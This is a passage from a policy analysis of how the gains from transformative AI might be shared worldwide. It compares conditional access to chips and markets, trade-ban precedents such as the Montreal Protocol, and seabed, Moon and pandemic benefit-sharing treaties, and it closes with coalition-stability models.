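Buyers have also been slow to switch to cheaper open models. MIT Sloan describes research by Nagle and Yue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. Closed models accounted for almost 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although customers could have saved about 70% by using suitable open ones instead. The usage and revenue shares imply that open models earned about a sixth as much per token as closed ones.

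Usage has since shifted, and Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* found open-weight models handling 69% of OpenRouter's tokens in a later snapshot. If they still earned a sixth as much per token as closed models, they would bring in only about 27% of the revenue. That would fit *State of AI* (2026), which found that customers use open models for large volumes of lower-value work and closed ones for the most valuable tasks. OpenRouter handles about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models and attracts customers who like to switch models, so open models probably have a smaller share elsewhere.

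Distributing models to customers may not make anyone very rich either. In *From Ideas to Actions*, Qu (2026) studied 29 companies in the market for running AI models. Qu found that distribution was the easiest route to profit for other companies to repeat, but its potential revenue was limited. Owning a frontier model offered investors more, but at exceptional cost. If Qu is right, a company that distributes a free model could make a steady profit without earning a windfall.

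The largest profits may come from something other than the models themselves. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that as models become interchangeable, profits move to firms with private data, close ties to customers, or cloud services that are costly to leave. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) likewise finds that open releases have not broken up existing oligopolies.

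Investors appear to expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that long-term American bond yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. But bond yields cannot show who will end up with the profits.

That probably depends on how scarce chips are. If they are plentiful, the Nairobi clinic keeps most of its $5 saving. If they are scarce, their owners might raise the cost of running the service from $1 to $5. The clinic would then save $1 compared with the closed model, and the chip owners would take the other $4. Chips have been scarce through most of the AI boom, and demand for them would presumably jump if anyone could download a transformative model.

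In that case, it would be easy after all to identify who owed a share of the gains. Five American firms own most of the world's AI computing power, and they include Google and Microsoft, which have no known pledge to share their gains. Publishing the winning model could therefore move much of the windfall from a laboratory that had promised to share it to cloud companies that had not. A tax on profits wherever they arose could still reach those companies, but a pledge signed only by AI laboratories would not cover them.

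## Making chips, cloud and markets depend on joining

A developer or government that refuses to share its gains may still need things that others control. Conditional access means letting it buy chips, rent computing power or enter a market only if it accepts certain obligations, here a duty to share. Unlike a norm, such a binding obligation would increase the number of developers and states committed to sharing.

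### When an outsider would join

An outsider joins when the access it would lose is worth more to it than the expected cost of sharing. For an AI developer, chips are valuable largely because they improve its chance of winning. Call that chance *p* with access and *p₀* without it. If winning is worth *W* and the winner would owe *L*, the developer joins when

(p − p₀)W > pL

Dividing both sides by *pW* shows that the developer joins if losing access would cut its chance of winning by a larger proportion than the share of the prize it must give away.

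Suppose that winning is worth $200 billion and the winner must give away $20 billion, or a tenth.

| Developer | Chance with access | Chance without | Loss from staying out | Expected cost of sharing | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-runner that buys its chips | 35% | 28% | $14 billion | $7 billion | Yes |
| Long shot that buys its chips | 2.5% | 2% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| Front-runner that makes its own chips | 35% | 33% | $4 billion | $7 billion | No |

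Both buyers join because losing access would cut their chances of winning by a fifth. Voluntary pledges tend to attract firms that are unlikely to win, but chips are worth more to a firm with better odds, so the front-runner has as much reason to join as a weaker firm. Firms that can manage without access stay out.

The threat also has to be believable. If the first front-runner sees only a 40% chance that its suppliers would cut it off, its expected loss falls to $5.6 billion and it refuses to join.

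### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a system of conditional access for AI safety. It would work in five steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law, for example by licensing AI firms, large training runs and big data centres. Data centres may not sell computing power to unlicensed firms.
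3. The organisation checks whether those laws work and certifies the state as a whole, leaving individual firms to national regulators.
4. Certified states refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and stop selling them chips.
5. After some notice, a state can keep its certificate only if its own law contains these trade limits.

Sanctions are often weak because each country would rather leave others to bear the burden of punishing outsiders. The last step addresses this by treating any country that keeps trading with outsiders as an outsider too. This makes the agreement fragile, and Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, it could set off a cascade in which the strict version of the agreement collapses.

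States could turn this into a sharing system by making certification depend on a law that collects part of any AI windfall. Like a treaty, this system could cover a laboratory that had refused every pledge, but not a military or intelligence project, because the proposal applies only to civilian AI.

Certifying states has some precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and colleagues note that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

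### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, later proposed in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that the United States and its allies offer other states a package of three commitments. Members would regulate the most advanced AI for safety. The states that gained most from it would fund benefits for other members, especially poorer ones. All members would keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous models away from non-members.

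States would receive a share of the gains partly in return for accepting the restrictions. They could choose among cash, cheap access to models, computing capacity and help adapting AI to local needs. O'Keefe warns that a state might take the chips or models and then leave. Cash seems safer, since a state that left with last year's payment would be no closer to building its own advanced AI.

The plan depends on advanced chips being made in only a few countries. O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90% of the supply chain's value. Taiwan's TSMC made about 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

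Members would also have to check what others did with their chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to do this for projects that use thousands of chips for months, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Inspectors for a sharing treaty would need these methods mainly to find a state's hidden AI projects, since they could check declared profits in company accounts.

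### How large a penalty it takes

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) simulated a similar problem, in which every country benefits from lower emissions but prefers that others pay for them. Club members had to keep a minimum price on carbon, and they charged a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joined only if it gained by doing so.

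| Required carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | No region joined |
| $12.50 or $25 | About 2% to 3% | Every region joined |
| $50 | 5% | The club achieved more than 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | Up to 10% | Some regions stayed out at every tariff |

The club failed at a carbon price of $100 because a higher price makes joining more expensive but doesn't raise the penalty for staying out. A sharing treaty would have the same difficulty. The threat of losing chips might be enough to persuade everyone to give up a tenth of a windfall, but not enough to persuade anyone to give up half.

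Tariffs have an advantage over chip bans because members profit from enforcing them. In one of Nordhaus's examples, the other rich countries have joined at $25 and the tariff is 4%. The United States then gains $44.1 billion a year by joining, whereas without the tariff it would lose $8.2 billion. Most of the difference comes from the tariffs it could charge the remaining outsiders. A chip ban costs the seller money, as when Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025.

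Nordhaus also left out payments between members, because bargaining over them can break up a coalition. If three countries agree to split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end. A sharing treaty can't leave payments out, so its designers would probably have to fix the formula in advance, perhaps as an equal sum per person, and let members negotiate only the rate.

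### What the Montreal Protocol's trade ban achieved

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used conditional access. The treaty's *Article 4*, published by UNEP, required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1 January 1990. It also provided for bans on products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, points out that a non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. A sharing treaty could likewise let an outsider that paid its share keep its access without signing.

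The Montreal Protocol had 170 parties by September 1999 (DeSombre, 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). It reached universal ratification in 2009, according to the WTO.

South Korea is the clearest example of the ban's influence. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that Korea could probably have made all the chemicals it needed, and expected giving them up to cost more than any aid it would get. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and it joined in 1992 after the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets.

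Money mattered too. Very few developing countries joined before members met in London in 1990, and India and China made it clear they would join only if they received enough financial help. Members created a fund, and participation rose quickly. The OECD found it impossible to separate the fund's effect from the ban's. In its account, the fund brought in the largest holdouts, which left the market outside the treaty so small that almost everyone else had reason to join. Brack reports that the negotiators themselves disagreed about the ban's purpose. Some wanted it to attract members, while others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

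DeSombre considers ozone depletion an unusually easy problem, partly because some of the companies that made the harmful chemicals also invented the substitutes and could profit from selling them. An AI company would have no comparable product to make up for the windfall it gave away. The biggest producers of the chemicals had also joined early, so members used the trade ban against countries that mattered less at the time. A sharing treaty would have to pressure the likely winner's home country, which is much harder to threaten.

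### American chip controls on China

The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales, but none requires sharing AI profits with the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped sales to many of them. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, reports objections that the rule was unenforceable and shut American companies out of key markets. The Trump administration dropped it in May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some form of tier system and using chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either from overtaking the United States in computing power.

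China has faced much stricter limits since October 2022, and for most of that time it could not have had them lifted by accepting any obligation. A ban with no conditions for lifting it can slow an outsider down, but it gives the outsider no reason to join.

The controls have hurt Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. But the company had trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia designed to fall within the original limits. American firms also spend far more, so nobody has measured precisely how much the controls contribute to China's shortage of computing power or its lag behind American models.

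Even if the controls have only a modest effect, they could give Washington a lot to bargain with. In the earlier toy calculation, a Chinese laboratory had a 27% chance of winning if the American lead averaged three months and an 8% chance if it averaged seven. If the controls account for four of the seven months, they cut China's chance by about 70%, so by the access rule China would gain by promising up to 70% of the prize in return for unrestricted chips. If they account for only one month, China would gain by promising up to about 30%. Either share is more than the Windfall Clause would take from a company with profits of 10% of world output. However, the 70% bargain would more than triple a rival's chance of winning, which is a good reason for the United States not to offer it.

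China also has other ways to get chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries. It is easier to attach conditions to chips that are rented than to chips that are sold, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, while a chipmaker cannot recall a chip it has shipped.

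Smuggling did not ruin the ozone treaty, although DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20% of the main chemicals then in use came from the black market. She expected demand for these chemicals to fall as old car air conditioners wore out. Demand for AI chips is likely to keep growing, so smugglers will have more reason to continue.

### Export law and American laboratories

American laboratories are easier for Washington to reach. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October an analysis in Lawfare described the government's growing control over releases as a de facto licensing system. This control gives Washington more leverage than any foreign coalition has. If it made sharing gains a condition of release for Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, coverage would rise to about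 81%, based on the June forecast.

American law might forbid collecting the money this way. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for processing licences. The government faced similar problems when it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. It got around them in January 2026 by arranging to charge the 25% as an import tariff while the chips passed through the United States. The arrangement shows that Washington can charge for access, but it does nothing for people in other countries because the money goes to the US Treasury.

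### The EU's code and the companies that refused it

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the law.

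Although Meta refused to sign the code, it must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on every company that offers such a model in the EU. The code is one way to show compliance. A company that does not sign has to show it by other means, and the Commission has said that it may ask such companies for more information. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model.

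Governments could use the same arrangement for sharing, by offering a convenient agreement to companies that volunteer and imposing a legal charge on the rest. A fine of 3% of turnover would be too small. In the Windfall Clause's main example, a signatory with profits of $5 trillion would owe $488 billion. If its turnover were $10 trillion, the fine would be $300 billion, so refusing to share would be cheaper.

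Exclusion from the market is a stronger threat. The EU produces about a sixth of world output. If a company's profits were spread in the same way, leaving the EU would cost it a sixth of them, or about 17%. The clause would take 10% of the company's profits if they equalled 2% of world output, and 18% if they equalled 10%, so leaving would cost more in the first case and slightly less in the second. Some companies might leave, as Meta partly did when its licences for some Llama models excluded European companies. A company that used its AI only inside its own business might never need to offer the model in Europe. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would also cover goods made with the AI.

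### Retaliation and trade law

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but China already has. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend a rule that extended its export limits to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended the new controls for a year. A coalition that threatened China's access to chips would have to expect similar retaliation.

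Withholding chips also guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Beijing was willing to give up some access to build its own industry. O'Keefe acknowledges that his plan would be "seriously weakened" if China became self-sufficient and stayed out of it. Offering China chips on fair terms might slow its push for self-sufficiency, but China would still have to trust a supplier that had cut it off before.

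Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. Trager and colleagues argue that its exceptions for safety and national security would cover the trade limits they propose, if the limits work and no less restrictive measure would. A ban meant to make a country share its profits would be harder to defend on those grounds. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law instead of stretching it. The World Trade Organization has had no working appeals body since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. In practice, the main risk is therefore retaliation.

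### When the gatekeeper is the likely winner

The United States has the most control over AI chips and is home to the companies most likely to reach advanced AI first, but it has not promised to share any of the gains. If it made others join a sharing agreement while staying out itself, the agreement would cover only those less likely to get there first. O'Keefe's plan avoids this problem only because it asks the United States to bind itself first.

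The United States' allies could in theory put pressure on it. Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, which depend on Dutch machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory for AI chips. If those countries acted together, they could deny American laboratories the hardware they need. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so an American laboratory could reasonably put the chance of a cut-off close to zero. European governments could threaten to close their markets instead, but they would risk losing access to the most useful technology in the world.

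### After someone has won

Conditional access works best before anyone has won. Chips already sold keep running after the seller cuts off supply, and a winner with transformative AI might soon design and build replacements. Other countries may also depend on the winner's AI by then, so cutting the winner off would hurt them more. In the access rule, *p₀* by then equals *p*, so the outsider would refuse to give up even a small share in return for access.

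Suppliers could ask for something more secure than a promise. For example, they could refuse to sell chips to a company until it placed shares in an independent trust, which would keep them even if the company later changed its mind. This would not work for a state project, because a government has no shares to hand over.

Another possibility is a chip that stops working unless its supplier renews a licence every few months. This would preserve some leverage over the winner after its victory, though a sufficiently capable winner might disable the lock. The licences would also give whoever controlled them power over every user of the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the lock. That would prevent one government from shutting down a rival on its own, but it would also let the winner's allies block enforcement.

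## Sharing treaties that the leading powers did not join

In 1982 governments agreed how to share the proceeds of mining the seabed, before any company had mined it commercially. They had made a vaguer agreement about the Moon in 1979, and they are now negotiating terms for sharing vaccines. The United States, usually among the countries best placed to profit, never joined the seabed or Moon agreements and has withdrawn from the vaccine negotiations.

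### The seabed bargain of 1982

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim it, and members must equitably share the financial benefits of mining it, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains. Members created the International Seabed Authority to license miners and collect their payments.

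A company that wanted a site had to propose an area big enough for two mines. The Authority would choose one half and reserve it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. Because the applicant did not know which half it would keep, it had no reason to offer one rich half and one poor one.

Once production began, the company would pay 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. Alternatively, it could pay a lower charge plus a share of its net proceeds. After it had recovered its costs, that share rose in brackets to 70% on returns above 20%. This top rate is higher than the Windfall Clause's 50%, but a miner that expected a windfall could avoid it by choosing the first option.

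President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He accepted most of it, including its rules on navigation, but not the part on seabed mining. Under that part, companies might have had to sell their technology to the Enterprise, an international mining body. Members would have had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and three quarters of them could eventually have changed the rules for everyone. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

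Congress had already passed a law in 1980. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that it lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license mining in international waters. The law originally required miners to pay a tax of 0.75% of the value of their metals into a fund, which would help meet America's sharing obligations if it joined a seabed treaty within ten years. A mine that sold $1 billion of metals a year would have paid $7.5 million, compared with $50 million at the Convention's opening rate. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined anything.

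### What the 1994 changes bought

By late 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, almost all of them from developing countries. Few of those countries had companies that could mine the seabed or much money to run the Authority. They agreed to rewrite the mining terms to suit the industrial states.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 5% of the metals' value, then 12%, or a lower charge plus a share of proceeds | Rates to be set later, similar to those for mining on land |
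| Technology | Miners had to sell it to the Enterprise if it could not buy it elsewhere | No such duty |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Members had to lend or guarantee the money | No such duty; the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Output | Capped to protect mines on land | No cap |
| Later changes to the system | Three quarters of members could bind the rest | Dropped |

The new terms also guaranteed the world's largest economy a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council if it joined.

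Most of the holdouts joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea after the 1994 Agreement changed its seabed mining rules. Germany, Japan, France and Britain had all joined by 1997, and the International Seabed Authority now has 172 member states as well as the European Union. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the Convention. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to block the two-thirds majority it needed. The other members still reserve a seat on the Authority's Council for the United States, and elected Italy to it in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would step aside if the United States joined.

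The dilution has cost members no royalties so far, because commercial mining has not begun. On a mine with annual sales of $1 billion, the old 12% charge would have raised $120 million a year, or about $700,000 for each member state. If members settle on 6%, they will get half that. The Enterprise lost more, because without money or technology from members it has never mined anything. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) describes it as "still in development".

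The bargain was probably still worth making, since without the industrial states the treaty would have had almost nobody to collect from. But the country whose objections had shaped much of it did not join. The gains may also be small. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council about a model in which seabed mining costs producers on land $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn.

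### The 2025 order

For four decades, no American company mined the international seabed under American law. Metal prices were too low, and banks and buyers might have doubted that a miner owned minerals that most of the world considered common property. The American defence company Lockheed Martin held licences from Washington, but in 2013 it obtained a contract from the Authority through a British subsidiary. This suggests the treaty constrained outsiders to some extent, but this was never tested, because nobody had a profitable mine.

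A test of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea began in March 2025, when The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that it would seek American permission to mine the seabed. Its subsidiaries were already exploring the Pacific under the treaty, with Nauru and Tonga as sponsors. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier, including in international waters (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He also asked officials to study whether a mechanism for sharing the benefits internationally was feasible, but the administration is not known to have proposed one.

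The company applied that month for a permit covering 25,160 square kilometres, according to S&P Global. In January 2026 NOAA merged the exploration licence and the mining permit into a single procedure. A day later the company filed under the new rule and raised the area to 65,000 square kilometres (Gibson Dunn, *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule*). NOAA certified an exploration application, and conservation groups sued in September, accusing the agency of withholding documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

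In November the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% on the morning of the announcement, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Investors seem to think an American permit is valuable regardless of what the treaty's members say about it.

The US government is willing to charge for minerals on its own seabed. Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of federal waters, or about 19 cents an acre. But since the 1980 tax expired, companies that mine in international waters under American law have not owed other countries any payment.

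Poorer countries could lose mining sites as well as royalties. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, applications made outside the 1982 treaty overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas it reserves for these countries, so the United States could grant the overlapping sites to other applicants.

The Authority has responded weakly. Its Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and The Metals Company's two subsidiaries sued. In July 2026 an international tribunal issued provisional orders without deciding who was right. The same month, the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract, although Greenpeace pointed out that data collected under it had gone into the American application. Members considered asking the tribunal whether they must refuse to recognise an outsider's claim to the minerals, but postponed the question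 to 2027. They have not finished their mining rules, and 46 countries want a moratorium or pause.

Pressure on the company's partners may work better. Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch firm, plans to operate the mining machinery. The Northern Miner's *Allseas ocean bottom mining contract violates UN law, Greenpeace-backed prof says* (2026) reports that a legal analysis backed by Greenpeace concluded that those plans "directly violated" the Convention. This is a campaign group's argument rather than a court ruling, but Switzerland and the Netherlands both belong to the treaty and could act against a company based on their territory. Members can put some pressure on an outsider that needs ships, ports or refineries in their countries.

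### The Moon Agreement

The 1979 Moon Agreement also made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but its members agreed to set up a system for sharing them only once mining was "about to become feasible". The system would give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

Seventeen countries are parties to the Moon Agreement: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. None of them has launched a person into space on its own rocket. France and India signed but never ratified the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China did not sign it.

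All three powers belong to the older Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids any country to claim the Moon as territory. The treaty is less clear about whether a company may own what it digs up there. In 2015 Congress gave American companies that right, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States launched with seven partners in 2020, treat extraction as compatible with the 1967 treaty.

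Some members of the Moon Agreement have since adopted the outsider's view. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have signed the Artemis Accords while remaining in the agreement. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and left the agreement in January 2024.

The Moon Agreement set no rates and nobody owed anything under it, so members had little to weaken to attract the space powers, and they never weakened it. Even these vague terms were not acceptable to the United States, which suggests that softer terms will not help much when a country objects to the principle of common ownership.

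### Viruses and vaccines

Countries that share viruses have had more success, because they hold something drug companies need. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would probably never get.

WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries send dangerous flu viruses to a network of laboratories. A vaccine maker that wants samples signs a contract with WHO, typically promising to donate, or sell at an affordable price, around a tenth of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic. Manufacturers that use the network also contribute a total of $28 million a year.

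The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts bind companies wherever they are based. An American vaccine maker that has signed one would still owe its doses even though the United States has left WHO. This is the clearest example here of a sharing duty that applies in a country outside the agreement, though no flu pandemic has yet tested it. The duty has a gap because the contracts depend on physical samples, and a company can now make some vaccines from a genetic sequence in a public database.

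WHO members adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to extend the idea to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it free. Countries cannot join until negotiators finish an annex on how the exchange of pathogens for products will work. The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

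The argument is mostly about who has to act first. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes a proposal from African countries to keep samples and data always in national or regional hands. A manufacturer would get access only by accepting the country's or region's data terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Others think this would give African countries little leverage, because companies can get the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that availability somewhere "is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". Some delegations told Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

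Trump began withdrawing from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025 and ended American participation in the talks on a pandemic agreement. By the time the withdrawal took effect a year later, members had softened the agreement so that companies need to transfer their technology only on mutually agreed terms, as countries with large drug industries, including the United States, had wanted. That concession remained after the United States left the talks, so a poor country that wants to make its own vaccines will have no right to the know-how.

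The United States has meanwhile sought its own supply of pathogen samples. In late 2025 it began negotiating health-aid agreements with African governments, and in draft terms it asked them to share pathogens without guaranteeing them any of the resulting vaccines. If enough countries accept, American companies will have less reason to sign agreements with WHO.

### The American position on AI

The United States has not joined any treaty that would require it to share the gains from AI, and it is wary of much weaker commitments. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

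A year later the United States did endorse the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit, along with more than 80 other countries. The part of it closest to sharing is a voluntary charter on widening access to basic AI resources. Neither declaration was binding, so legal force cannot explain why the United States accepted one and not the other. The New Delhi text emphasised spreading the technology more, which suits a country that sells it. Dennis and colleagues note that some American officials have openly favoured wider access to American AI to counter rivals' influence.

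Despite the endorsement, the Trump administration still opposed international rules on AI. At the same summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. That month the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the membership of a new UN scientific panel on AI. In November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

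An American government with these views might sign a text about access to AI, particularly if it helped American companies find customers, but would be much less likely to accept a duty to pay. The administration has discussed giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but not people in other countries.

### Where the comparison fails

The seabed and the Moon lie outside every country, so treaty members can say that an unlicensed miner is taking something that belongs to them. But an AI company builds its models with its own engineers, on chips it has bought or rented, usually in its home country. Other people may have a moral claim to a share because the company drew on the world's knowledge, but their governments cannot easily treat the model as stolen. An AI company can also move its profits and some of its computing abroad, while a mine has to stay where the ore is.

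The leading AI developers also already have revenue, shareholders and lobbyists, whereas seabed miners had no profits to protect in 1982. The seabed treaty's members lost little by waiting a decade, but AI developers' prospects change from month to month. The Convention took 12 years to come into force. At that pace, a sharing treaty for AI that opened for signature today would take effect in late 2038, almost eight years after the Metaculus forecasters' median date for AGI.

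The sums are also much larger for AI. A seabed mine with $1 billion of sales would have paid at most $120 million a year under the old flat charge, while a company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would owe $251 billion under the Windfall Clause. The United States would therefore have much more to lose by joining an AI treaty than it did by joining the seabed treaty, but other countries would also have more reason to press it to join.

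A single AI model can serve customers everywhere, whereas the nickel in one battery cannot also go into another. Dennis and colleagues also observe that software tends to spread more easily than physical technology. Some of the gains from AI would therefore reach other countries even without a treaty, but the profits would not.

The flu framework is the closest match because its leverage comes from something a company needs rather than from ownership of a place. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the supply of chips. But a vaccine maker needs new samples whenever the virus changes, whereas the first developer to reach advanced AI can keep running it on the chips it already has.

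## What universal coverage would require

A sharing duty covers every possible winner only if no contender can escape it by declining to sign. This could happen if every contender joined an agreement, if international law bound those that refused, or if governments took a share of the winner's profits without its consent. The contenders are the developers and states with a realistic chance of being first, and there are far fewer of them than the world's 190-odd countries.

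### Why large coalitions are unstable

No world government exists to force states to keep an agreement, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models countries that each decide whether to contribute to something that benefits all of them. In the simplest version, contributing costs a country *c*, and each contribution is worth *d* to every country, including those that contribute nothing. Because *c* is larger than *d*, no country would contribute alone.

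Members of an agreement decide together, so they gain by contributing once the number of members times *d* exceeds *c*. Membership settles at the smallest number that meets this condition. If one member left, the rest would no longer gain by contributing and would stop, so the departing country would be worse off. Another country would do better to stay out, because the members will contribute whether or not it joins.

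One of Barrett's examples has five countries, with *c* = 4 and *d* = 3. Two countries join and get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. A third member would get 5, less than the 6 it gets by staying out, so nobody else joins. If all five contributed, each would get 11. The table applies the same rule to other values of *d*.

| Value of each contribution to every country | Gain to each country if all five contribute | Countries that join | Share of the possible gain achieved |
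|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 40% |

Coalitions can shrink as the stakes rise because the threat to punish a country for leaving stops being believable. When contributions are very valuable, the remaining members would rather keep contributing than carry out the punishment. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found that such agreements achieve little when many countries are involved. Even if countries always keep the treaties they sign, international law doesn't oblige them to sign. Later economists found that large coalitions can be stable under other assumptions about costs, even when the gains are large.

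Whether the warning applies to AI depends partly on who gets paid. If a treaty pays everyone in the world, a country's citizens collect their share even if their government stays out, much as in Barrett's model. If it pays only members' citizens, governments have a reason to join, but people whose governments refuse are excluded. Under either design, countries outside the treaty also benefit from a safer race.

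In Barrett's model, cooperation is easier to sustain in small groups, and two countries can always sustain it fully. The United States and China are home to nearly all the developers likely to reach advanced AI first, so an agreement between them could come close to full coverage. But Barrett assumes that all countries are identical. The United States is ahead, so it would expect to pay out more than it received, and it might refuse terms that two evenly matched countries would accept.

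Fear of a disaster could lead countries to cooperate. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that treaties can easily coordinate countries if they know exactly what would trigger a catastrophe and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. If they are unsure of the trigger, coordination normally collapses. Governments that wanted to share the gains to prevent a reckless race would face this uncertainty, since nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before rushing to deploy it becomes catastrophic.

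### Pledges that wait for other pledges

A participation threshold, which keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough parties have joined, removes the danger of being the only one bound. In the earlier example of two racing firms, a firm that stayed out while its rival signed got 0.70 on average, more than the 0.60 it would have got by signing too. If each pledge takes effect only once both have signed, a firm that stays out gets only 0.58, because its rival isn't bound either, so it does better to sign.

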